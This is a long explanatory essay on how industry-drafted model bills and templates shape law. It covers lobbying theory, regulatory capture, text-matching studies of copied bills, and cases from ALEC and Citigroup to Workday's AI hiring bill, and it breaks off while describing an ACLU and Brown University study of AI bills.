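# How industry-written templates and model documents shape the rules for AI

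## How a draft text becomes the default rule

Officials who need a rule for artificial intelligence often start from a document that someone outside government has already written. Companies and trade associations publish draft laws, safety policies, reporting forms and technical standards. Although no law required it, the AI developer Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which ties work on more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that by early 2024 some policy experts feared such announcements were setting the agenda for regulation.

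A template is a text written for others to reuse, such as a form, a standard, a ready-made policy or a model bill, which is a draft law that a group offers to legislators in several places to introduce. Default content is what a rule contains unless someone makes the effort to change it. If a reporting form has no box for energy use, the regulator will not learn about energy use until somebody notices the gap and argues for a new box. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A template need not involve capture, since an industry can write a rule that serves everybody.

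### Why a ready draft tends to stick

Legislators are short of time, and most know little about most of what they vote on. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, base a theory of lobbying on this shortage. In their model, a legislator cares about many issues but has only a small office to do the work that advancing any of them requires, while a lobbyist specializes in a few. New technology widens this gap in expertise. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that no legislature can gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed technology rules need, and that regulators therefore turn to experts in the firms they regulate.

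In Hall and Deardorff's model, a lobbyist's help works like a grant to the office's budget of effort. A simplified version goes as follows. An office has *e* hours to divide between issue A and everything else, and one hour buys one unit of progress, so that

P_A + P_O = e,

where P_A is progress on issue A and P_O is progress on all other issues. A lobbyist who hands over material for a speech that the legislator had already decided to give makes a simple grant of *g* hours, and the right-hand side becomes e + g. The legislator can spend the saved hours on anything, and may well spend most of them elsewhere. With a matching grant, the help arrives only alongside the office's own work. If each hour on A brings *m* extra hours' worth of help, the budget becomes

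P_A / (1 + m) + P_O = e.

Progress on A now takes less of an office's own time than progress on anything else. An office that spends 20 hours on A gets 40 hours of work done if a lobbyist matches its time hour for hour.

A finished draft bill is close to a pure matching grant, because it helps only a member who also contributes effort. It has no legal effect until a member introduces it and puts staff time and goodwill into it, but it saves that member weeks of drafting. Hall and Deardorff list material for formulating proposals and amendments among the things lobbyists supply.

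On this account, lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them, above all committed allies and members with productive offices, such as committee leaders. They don't need to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff find the evidence for vote-buying mixed at best, citing a careful study of farm groups, which raised their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill. Public interest groups with no campaign money can give the same help with research and drafting, and often do, but they have fewer people to do it. Industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by Wei and colleagues.

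A shared text also helps people avoid an argument. A company that sells in thirty states would rather follow one rule than thirty, and a legislator who borrows a neighbouring state's wording can point to a place where it already works. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want the law to codify what they already do, which would spare them new compliance costs and force their competitors to meet the same standard. Another interviewee called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence. A trade association's text looks like a consensus, even though the largest members may have had more say over it than the rest.

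Once a draft exists, later authors mostly edit it. To change a clause, an opponent has to find it, write a better one and win votes for it, while its supporters don't have to do anything to keep it. Omissions are harder to fix because there is no text to object to. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before any proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the draft law looks like.

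American rulemaking gives a rough idea of how hard it is to change a text once it has been published. Federal agencies publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and then issue a final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) summarises Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it changed nothing in the binding text. Some of those comments may have asked for no change, so the figure may overstate how often agencies rejected requests. It still suggests that someone who comments on a published draft has a poor chance of changing it.

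Some laws adopt an outside document by naming it instead of copying its text, a practice called incorporation by reference. Whoever writes that document writes part of the law. Wei and colleagues describe how a company can participate actively in a standards body whose standards regulators then adopt. Many civil society groups lack the staff and money to participate in such bodies, while industry usually has both.

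### What counts as capture

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. An industry may want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, power over substitute and complementary products, and price-fixing. It usually prefers barriers to entry over cash, because it would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Producers tend to win because they are few and well informed, while consumers are many and unorganised. Stigler took that part of the argument from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

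Stigler's worked example was state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Comparing limits across the states, Stigler found that they were looser where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (trucks threatened the railways mainly on short hauls) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In this analysis he compared the limits with the interests they affected, but did not trace who had drafted them.

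Later writers have qualified Stigler's claim. An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholesale replacement of the policy and the agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public still benefits from having it. The distinction matters for templates because a law based on an industry draft can be weaker than it should be and still be better than no law. Carpenter also drew attention to capture that loosens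 rules, whereas Stigler had mostly described rules that keep rivals out.

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described what she called information capture. As Tran and colleagues summarise her argument, well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical information they submit. All of that information may be accurate. A two-hundred-page template could have this effect if nobody outside the industry had the staff to read it closely.

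So a follower of Stigler would search a draft for clauses that shut out competitors, while a follower of Wagner would ask who else had managed to read it. Wei and colleagues combine these ideas in a definition that requires both that a policy outcome goes against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers brought it about. This excludes bad policy that industry did not influence and good laws that industry successfully lobbied for.

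Their interviewees generally did not expect the kind of capture Stigler described, in which companies use regulation to keep out competitors, to occur in AI. Most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed this use of regulation, and one of them thought companies were not seeking such barriers because their products were not yet profitable. That explanation, given in early 2024, is less convincing now.

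### The case for letting industry draft

Unlike governments, firms that build AI models know which tests exist, what the tests cost, and which requirements an engineer could meet. An official who writes a testing rule without that knowledge may demand something impossible, or something easy and useless. Wei and colleagues accept this point and call some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

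*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues for private bodies over a central government regulator. It accepts that such a regulator could fall under industry's sway, even without corruption, but treats the regulated firms as only part of the problem. AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, health care providers, media companies and many others, who would all try to influence the regulator too. It adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competition in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. If that is right, excluding AI companies from drafting the rules would leave the work to other interested parties, whose text would not necessarily be more public-spirited.

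Dickinson also starts from lawmakers' ignorance, but argues that if only the dominant firms know enough to write the rules, early statutes will entrench those firms. Dickinson therefore concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law on fraud, injury and contract.

The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone in government can check what industry hands over. The former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues an example from a hearing on cryptocurrency. An exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they gave Congress real expertise mixed with points that suited the company. A template contains the same mixture. A reader who could separate the two would need the template much less, so the case for relying on industry expertise and the worry about capture tend to grow together.

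### What researchers have measured in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and control of information in 9.

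Interviews can uncover private dinners and meetings that leave no public record, but they cannot show how much any of this changed a rule. People who are shown a printed list may also name things because they are on it. Agenda-setting is a broad category that includes both warnings about an arms race with China and company policies that become default standards, so the figure of 15 is not a count of people who had seen a template become law. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

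Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including direct involvement in rulemaking, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a pool they had gathered themselves and 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds had little to do with drafting: attempts to shape public debate, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and evading existing law or straining its meaning.

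The counts depend heavily on the method. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own pool and in 3% of the Reuters articles. Two annotators read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues offer a good catalogue of tactics, but they make no causal claim and do not try to measure how much capture occurs. The catalogue is particularly weak on templates, because reporters seldom see a lobbyist email a draft to a legislator's office.

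In November 2026, Tran and colleagues studied comments that companies and others had openly submitted on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664 of the longer comments and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Businesses cited less than most other groups, although Wagner's theory would predict that they flood agencies with technical references. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which suggests that firms leave the legal argument to their associations.

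Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They did find that 38 commenters, from companies, universities, associations and civil society, produced over half of all citations to a commenter's own work, but they could not test whether any of this evidence influenced a regulator. They also counted citations rather than proposed wording, and they removed supplementary attachments. A company that attached a complete draft rule to a two-page comment would therefore appear to have contributed little.

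### Four tests for an industry text

Two texts with similar wording are probably related, but the similarity gives little evidence of how. A statute and a company policy may share a sentence because the legislator copied the company, because the company copied an earlier government document, or because both copied the same standard. Lawyers also commonly reuse stock phrases. Text matching, which uses computers to find identical or nearly identical sentences, detects the overlap in all these cases but doesn't distinguish between them.

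Proof that lawmakers copied a draft does not show that the draft changed the outcome. If Hall and Deardorff are right, the sponsor often wanted such a law anyway, and the draft only saved labour. Tran and colleagues report Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Influence is just as easy to miss, because a company that persuades a legislature to delete a section leaves no shared wording behind.

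Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Who wrote the text? A company may have drafted a bill itself. Legislators may have written one after studying what companies do. Or companies may only have lobbied to change a bill that somebody else wrote.
2. How much of it survived? The answer needs the successive versions side by side, and some judgement about weight, since one altered definition can matter more than ten pages of shared boilerplate.
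3. What rule did it displace? A modest text is a gain where the alternative was no rule, and a loss where a stricter bill was about to pass. A weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws can leave people with less protection than they had before.
4. What did it change in practice? A law that codifies a company's existing policy may cost that company nothing in the first year. It can still bind rivals that had no such policy, and it turns a promise that the company could have dropped into a duty, provided that somebody enforces it.

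## Model bills before AI

US state legislators were borrowing model bills on asbestos lawsuits, school vouchers and data privacy before they had to write rules for AI. The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. It brings mostly Republican state legislators together with companies, and it now offers a model act on AI as well. *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that about a third of all state legislators belonged to ALEC at the time, along with several hundred companies. A legislator paid $50 a year, and a company paid between $7,000 and $25,000.

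### From task force to committee room

An ALEC bill starts in a task force, where legislators and company representatives work together on one area of policy. ALEC's senior director of policy acknowledged that companies, attorneys and other outside sources write most of the drafts. The task force and then the board of directors vote on a draft, and ALEC circulates the approved text to legislators across the country. Meeting minutes obtained by the New York Times showed that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted, and Hertel-Fernandez concludes that companies appear to hold a veto. ALEC maintains that legislators always have the final say.

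With separate task forces, companies also don't have to agree with each other. A national business association tries not to offend any of its members, so it often takes bland positions. In ALEC, prison companies could work on sentencing laws while online schools worked on course requirements. The National Restaurant Association used ALEC to distribute a bill that let states override city rules on paid sick leave.

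Legislators get ALEC's finished model bills at its conferences or from its website. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a state legislator he would take the ideas home, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" ALEC also answers research questions and sends witnesses to testify for its bills.

Other drafts come directly from a lobbyist. Joe Haveman, a Michigan senator, sponsored a bill to protect the packaging company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims after a lobbyist showed him a draft. "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," he told reporters from USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, who jointly investigated copied bills. A legislature's own lawyers usually put a member's proposal into legal form, but they may have little to do if it arrives already drafted. In 2017 the office of Wisconsin's Assembly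 speaker sent Wisconsin's legislative lawyers a document containing a model bill on campus speech and asked for it to be "drafted as stated".

Co-sponsors may never see a bill's text. In Pennsylvania, House members recruit them with a short memo that doesn't include the bill's wording or name its author. One representative, Thomas Murt, had put his name to 72 copied bills, though he was the main sponsor of only one. Thirteen of the 72 became law. Murt said he had no way of knowing where the bills came from.

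In committee, the sponsor has to explain the bill, often with help from the people who wrote it. The Asbestos Transparency Act, an ALEC model, makes people with an asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. When Jerry Sonnenberg introduced it in the Colorado senate in 2017, he relied on witnesses he called "my experts". One of them, Mark Behrens, co-chaired the ALEC task force on civil justice and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. Sonnenberg later said he had not known about Behrens's connection to the Chamber. A Democratic member questioned the 26-page bill's technical language, called the bill "a gift to defendants" and voted against it. Colorado rejected the bill that year and again in 2018, though 12 other states passed versions of it.

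### Drafters whom the states appoint

The Uniform Law Commission also writes one text for many states, but state governments choose its members and have done so since 1892. The members are all lawyers, including judges, professors and serving legislators, and they work without pay. A small committee prepares each draft, usually with a law professor as the main writer. Companies and consumer groups can attend as observers and suggest wording, but they cannot vote. The full commission then reviews the text line by line, normally at two or more annual meetings, before each state casts one vote.

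A company that wants a clause in a uniform act has to persuade members of the Uniform Law Commission, who do not depend on its dues, though it can still afford to attend more meetings than most consumer groups. The commission's most successful product is the Uniform Commercial Code, written with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The code governs sales, bank deposits and secured loans in much the same way across the country. State legislatures can change or ignore a uniform act.

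### How text matching works

To measure copying across hundreds of thousands of bills, researchers use software that lines up two texts word by word. Most have used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, developed in 1981 to compare genetic sequences. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool that data science fellows built to trace state bills, adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. It looks for the stretch of text with the highest total.

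Suppose a model bill contains the sentence "The company shall delete the record within thirty days." This nine-word sentence scores 18 when compared with itself. Three other sentences might score as follows.

| Sentence in a state bill | Matching words | Mismatches and gaps | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company must delete the customer record within thirty days. | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| The company shall not delete the record within thirty days. | 9 | 1 | 17 |
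| Within a month, businesses must erase any data they hold about a person. | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first sentence is clearly related to the model. The second reverses the model's meaning but scores higher than the first. The third imposes much the same duty in different words, and the software almost completely misses it. If two unrelated bills both contain the sentence "This act takes effect on the first day of July," those ten words score 20, more than any of the sentences about records.

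Chance matches are less of a problem with longer passages. DSSG found a decent set of matches by keeping only scores above 100, but a higher cutoff also misses more real copies. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied the same algorithm to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Half of its 225 million comparisons scored 18 or less, and only about 1.3 million scored above 100.

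They also corrected for boilerplate, the stock legal language that appears in bills on every subject. For each matched passage, they measured how far its vocabulary resembled that of 1,000 other matches chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *S* is the original score and *c* is the average resemblance, the corrected score is

S* = S × (1 − c).

If the sentence about July has an average resemblance of 0.8, its score drops from 20 to 4. If a sentence about deleting records has a resemblance of 0.2, its score drops only from 14 to 11.2.

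Paraphrase is harder to detect. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, trained language models on pairs of congressional bill passages that people had sorted into five classes, from identical to unrelated. The researchers first selected pairs that an existing language model rated as very similar, then removed boilerplate. Human readers judged that 51% of the remaining 4,721 pairs shared no policy idea. Software that looks for similar meaning can therefore also raise many false alarms, so someone still has to read the matches.

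### What the 2019 investigation counted

In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the largest count of copied bills by news organizations. More than 30 reporters worked on the two-year project, according to USA Today. The two newspapers compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress, covering about eight years. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from a model, and more than 2,100 of these became law.

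About 1% of the bills were therefore near-complete copies, and roughly a fifth of the copies passed. The 1% figure is a minimum, because the software could not detect bills that reworded a model's ideas or were based on a model the reporters didn't have. In a separate analysis, the Center found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases but traced the origins of only dozens. The pass rate is hard to interpret without the rate for similar bills that weren't copied from a model. The totals count every introduction, so one model can appear many times. A bill against the use of foreign law in American courts was introduced 53 times.

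More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. Others came from liberal groups or dealt with matters such as registering sex offenders and helping members of the military vote. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors, and half said they knew they had sponsored a model. Twenty either didn't know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill, and five insisted they had written the entire bill, though its text matched a model nearly word for word.

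Farrell (2019), in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, argued that political scientists had concretely measured special-interest bill writing before the project, although one of its reporters had suggested that nobody had. For example, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business group with state bills from 1995 to 2013.

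### Which legislators copy

For his study of ALEC, Hertel-Fernandez used a leaked internal list of the 231 ALEC bills that states enacted in 1995 and a survey of legislators from that year. The median state passed three of the bills, and Virginia passed the most, with 21. His statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy work, compared with about two where they spent the most. Conservative state governments also passed more ALEC bills.

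He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. On average, about 15% of the bills they sponsored matched an ALEC model, but the median was 3%, so a minority of legislators did most of the copying. Members with no committee leadership posts took a predicted 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for members with three or more posts. The gap was wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35% for those with no posts and 10% for those with three or more. Ideology mattered more than party. About 36% of the legislators who were not Republicans had sponsored an ALEC bill.

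These results support Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists subsidise the work of legislators who already agree with them. They fit less well with the prediction that help goes mainly to productive offices such as those of committee leaders. A ready-made bill may be an exception because it replaces staff work, and committee leaders already have staff. An Oregon representative who praised ALEC as a resource in 2012 had two assistants: his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was not in session.

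The data are old and come from ALEC itself, which had reasons to exaggerate, although Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all of the laws it claimed in the ten states he checked to real ones. The data also show only a correlation, so some of these legislators might have passed similar laws without a model. The same states tended to pass ALEC bills in later years, but the correlation was moderate (0.43 between 1995 and 2009).

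### Citigroup's swaps bill

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act barred banks that dealt in certain swaps from some kinds of federal assistance, pushing them to move those trades into separate companies. In October 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to exempt most of these trades from this rule. New Hampshire Public Radio's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013) reports that 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected a draft by Citigroup's lobbyists, which the New York Times and Mother Jones had obtained. Legislators had copied two paragraphs exactly, except for making two words plural.

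Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat, voted for the bill in committee without knowing who had drafted it, then voted against it on the House floor once he found out. Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, saw no problem with members using outside drafts, because the member who proposes a text has to defend it. His argument would be stronger if members knew whose text they were defending, but lobbyists do not have to disclose the drafts they hand over.

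The bill seemed to have little chance in the Senate. But *Congress's Rollback of the Dodd-Frank Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2015) describes how, in December 2014, Congress put an amendment to the same rule into a spending bill that the government needed to keep running. Davis Polk's *Swaps Pushout Provision Amended*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that banks then had to move out only certain swaps tied to asset-backed securities. The amendment served Citigroup's aim even though the 2013 bill had failed. The original rule was already weak, since it exempted hedging and swaps on interest rates and currencies.

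### Amendments to Europe's data protection law

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012. A year later the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that members of the European Parliament had proposed amendments that closely resembled papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law* reports that dozens of the amendments appeared to be copied word for word, and that members often could not remember their own amendments.

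A website called LobbyPlag then compared the lobby papers with the amendments. The Daily Dot reported 64 amendments with text identical to a lobbying document. According to the Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief*, between 23% and 25% of the amendments from each of three British members contained lobby content.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found some of the copied text in the opinion that the internal market committee adopted, including in a definition of "pseudonymous data". That committee only advised on the law. The civil liberties committee was in charge of it and had not yet published its own amendments, as Agence Europe's *Industry scores data protection points at EP* noted at the time. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, warned that counting lobbyists' amendments fell far short of explaining the outcome.

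The regulation that the EU adopted in 2016 went against the industry papers on some important points. The American Chamber of Commerce had wanted lower fines for data-mining companies, but the maximum rose from the Commission's proposed 2% of worldwide turnover to 4%. The final text defines pseudonymisation but still treats pseudonymised information as personal data. A member could therefore take a quarter of their amendments from lobbyists without that much of the law coming from them. In late 2025 the Commission proposed changes to EU digital rules, and Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reports an analysis by campaign groups that found the industry's arguments in the proposal.

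### Amazon and Virginia's privacy law

In 2021, Virginia became the second state, after California, to pass a consumer privacy law. Its chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, told The Markup (2022), a news site, that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* reports that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over the preceding five years.

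Amazon did not invent the underlying model. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, traces it to the Washington Privacy Act, which Washington State legislators first introduced in 2019 but never passed, largely because they disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue. Virginia was the first state to enact a law based on that model, and it left enforcement to the attorney general alone. By December 2025, 18 of the 19 state laws that Francis classed as comprehensive followed the Washington framework. They covered about 108 million people, compared with 39 million under California's law.

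The Washington framework had begun to spread almost immediately. In April 2021 The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* identified 14 states with bills that used the same framework or a weaker one. California's law was awkward for other states to copy because it began as a ballot initiative, and a second initiative and repeated rounds of regulation kept changing it. Francis also points to coordinated lobbying for the Washington framework.

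Later states kept the structure but changed important parts of it. Virginia defined a "sale" of personal data as an exchange for money. Colorado added "other valuable consideration", which also covers trading data for services. Colorado and Connecticut required businesses to respect browser signals that opt users out of data sales. Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data altogether, as EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) notes. But Issue One's *Laboratories of Capture* describes how technology and healthcare groups steadily weakened a strong bill in Connecticut.

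The privacy advocacy group EPIC and the consumer group PIRG failed nine of the 19 laws, including Virginia's, and gave Maryland's a B-minus and California's a B-plus (LexisNexis, 2025). The grades reflect what the two groups want from a privacy law, but their range shows how much states could change within one framework. Virginia's residents had no comprehensive privacy law before 2021, so even a weak one gave them new rights.

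### UCITA

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set contract rules for software and other digital information. The Uniform Law Commission produced it, but software publishers were its main supporters. It would have made licence terms easier to enforce when customers see them only after paying or accept them with a click. The project started as an addition to the Uniform Commercial Code. After the American Law Institute withdrew in 1999, the commission issued the text on its own.

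Virginia and Maryland passed UCITA in 2000, Maryland with extra consumer protections, and no other state followed. Libraries, consumer groups and many state attorneys general opposed it, as did insurers and other large companies that bought a lot of software. They objected, among other things, to provisions that let a vendor disable a customer's software remotely during a dispute. The commission later removed that power, but the opposition continued. Iowa, North Carolina and a few other states passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that applied UCITA through another state's law. The commission stopped promoting the act in 2003.

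### Why some drafts spread

Researchers compared more than 1,800 model bills with a large collection of state bills and found matches for only 360, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lobbyists' model legislation unmasked*. The contrast between UCITA and the Virginia law suggests that organised opposition has a large effect on which model bills succeed, though four or five cases are too few to prove it. UCITA would have imposed costs on insurers and other businesses with their own lawyers and lobbyists, whereas a weak privacy law harms millions of people, few of whom will ever hear of the bill.

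The more open process may have hurt UCITA too. Its opponents could study the text over years of public meetings, whereas Kildee learned who had drafted the swaps bill only after the committee vote. A bill can also stay obscure because of a technical title or be awkward to oppose because of an attractive one. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, and Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a hospital company, promoted a model bill on experimental drugs and tested the name "Right to Try" on focus groups. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the bill passed in 41 states before Congress adopted a version in 2018, although patients had been able to get experimental drugs through a federal programme since the 1970s.

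A draft is also more likely to pass if legislators can change parts of it without having to rewrite the whole. A state could add a right or widen a definition in the Washington framework and still pass the rest. UCITA was a long contract code with closely connected provisions, so a state that rewrote it would have lost much of the uniformity that justified it. A draft also needs someone to get it through the legislature. ALEC meets the same legislators every year, and the swaps provision finally passed as part of a bill that Congress could not easily reject.

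### The case for one text

Each new definition of "sale" or "sensitive data" may require a national business to conduct another legal review and change its systems again, and a small firm has fewer customers over whom to spread that cost. *State Privacy Landscape 2025* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that diverging state laws burden businesses and confuse consumers. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026), which counts 21 broad state privacy laws, argues that a federal standard would simplify compliance and give all Americans the same basic protection. Amazon told Reuters reporters Kirkham and Dastin that it also preferred a federal law to a "patchwork" of state ones.

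The Uniform Commercial Code shows that uniform state laws can save money. Model bills do so less reliably because legislatures keep amending what they borrow. Francis finds that the Washington framework is becoming more fragmented as states add new rights and requirements each year. The cost argument also doesn't favour any particular text, since companies would have a uniform rule on selling sensitive data if every state adopted Maryland's ban.

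## AI bills drafted by companies in the American states

Workday, which sells personnel software to more than half of the Fortune 500, also argued for uniformity when states began to write AI bills. In October 2023 its lobbyist Chandler Morse told Maryland legislators that states should settle on a common model so that regulation "doesn't collapse under its own weight". In early 2024 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, obtained a copy of Workday's own model, which was marked "confidential" but had apparently circulated widely among state legislators and their aides. The site's article *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reports that bills in six states closely resembled the model's central parts.

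### Workday's model bill

The model bill dealt with automated decision tools, which use AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or promote. Companies would have to write impact assessments, which review a tool's likely effects, but they could do this themselves without an independent audit. Workers who believed a tool had harmed them could not sue under the law.

Legislators in New York and Washington State introduced their bills on 8 January 2024. Connecticut and Rhode Island followed on 7 February, Illinois a day later and California on 15 February. James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's bill, told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, and had talked to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator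 with a similar bill. Her press release quoted Morse as saying of the bill that Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

Maroney also ran a working group of legislators from many states who tried to keep their AI bills consistent. An earlier version of the group had helped spread Connecticut's privacy law, which is related to the Virginia law that began with Amazon's draft. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the AI group on 1 March 2024. Legislators had already introduced all six bills by then, so the presentation cannot have caused the resemblances, although it may have affected later amendments. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois. The wording could have reached those states through other legislators, without any further work by the company.

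Another Workday lobbyist, Jarrell Cook, told Washington legislators that most of them do not run for office thinking about AI "as often as we do". Hall and Deardorff give a similar explanation for why legislators accept help from lobbyists. Maroney and Shavers both wanted to regulate AI, and Workday could save them time.

### The "controlling factor" clause

Bills in at least six states contained nearly the same clause. It limited the law to tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision about a person.

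Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for a warehouse job, half of them from people aged 40 or over. Its software scores and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter has time to read only the top 40 applications, from which he picks ten people to interview. If 30 of those 40 applications come from people under 40 and ten from older people, the recruiter reads 15% of the younger group's applications and 5% of the older group's. Even if he chooses fairly among the 40 he reads, the other 360 applicants have no chance of an interview.

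The retailer can say that a recruiter chose every interviewee, and the software company can say that it sold the product to help recruiters set priorities. If that means the tool is not the controlling factor, nobody has to do the assessment that might have found the gap between age groups, and the retailer doesn't have to tell applicants about the software. Applicants could still bring a case under existing age discrimination law, but they would have little reason to suspect discrimination.

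The words "developed and marketed" weaken the clause further, because they focus on the seller's intentions. An employer might let a general ranking product decide almost everything, even though the seller advertised it as an assistant. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that the clause creates "a loophole that swallows the entire law".

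Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed person uses its suggestions, stays in control and is responsible for the result. Some threshold seems necessary, because without one a bill might cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. An employer who reads every application carefully also has a fair claim to lighter duties. But the employer decides whether it meets Workday's description of human control, and under Workday's model no outsider checks that decision.

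Workday also defended impact assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with that state's bill. Critics answered that state offices lack the staff, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace. Scherer objected that a company assessing its own product has a conflict of interest that an independent auditor would not. An assessment can still make a company look for problems and leave a document that an investigator can demand later, but only if the company accepts that the law covers its tool.

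Workday had a direct interest in this question. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, had sued the company after more than 100 employers that used its software rejected him. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday said the case had no merit.

None of the six bills became law in 2024. Connecticut's bill passed the state senate, but the House never voted on it after the governor threatened a veto. The California bill passed the state assembly and stalled in the senate at the end of August. Colorado passed a related law in May 2024, though legislators later postponed it. As enacted, it covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which would probably have included the retailer's ranking software.

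### How often AI bills match a model

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, searched 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 for text from three model bills. The first was Workday's. The second was the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, published in December 2023. The third was ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, finalised in August 2024.

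The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. They then measured similarity by the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into another. They classed a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences were each at least 80% similar to a sentence in the bill.

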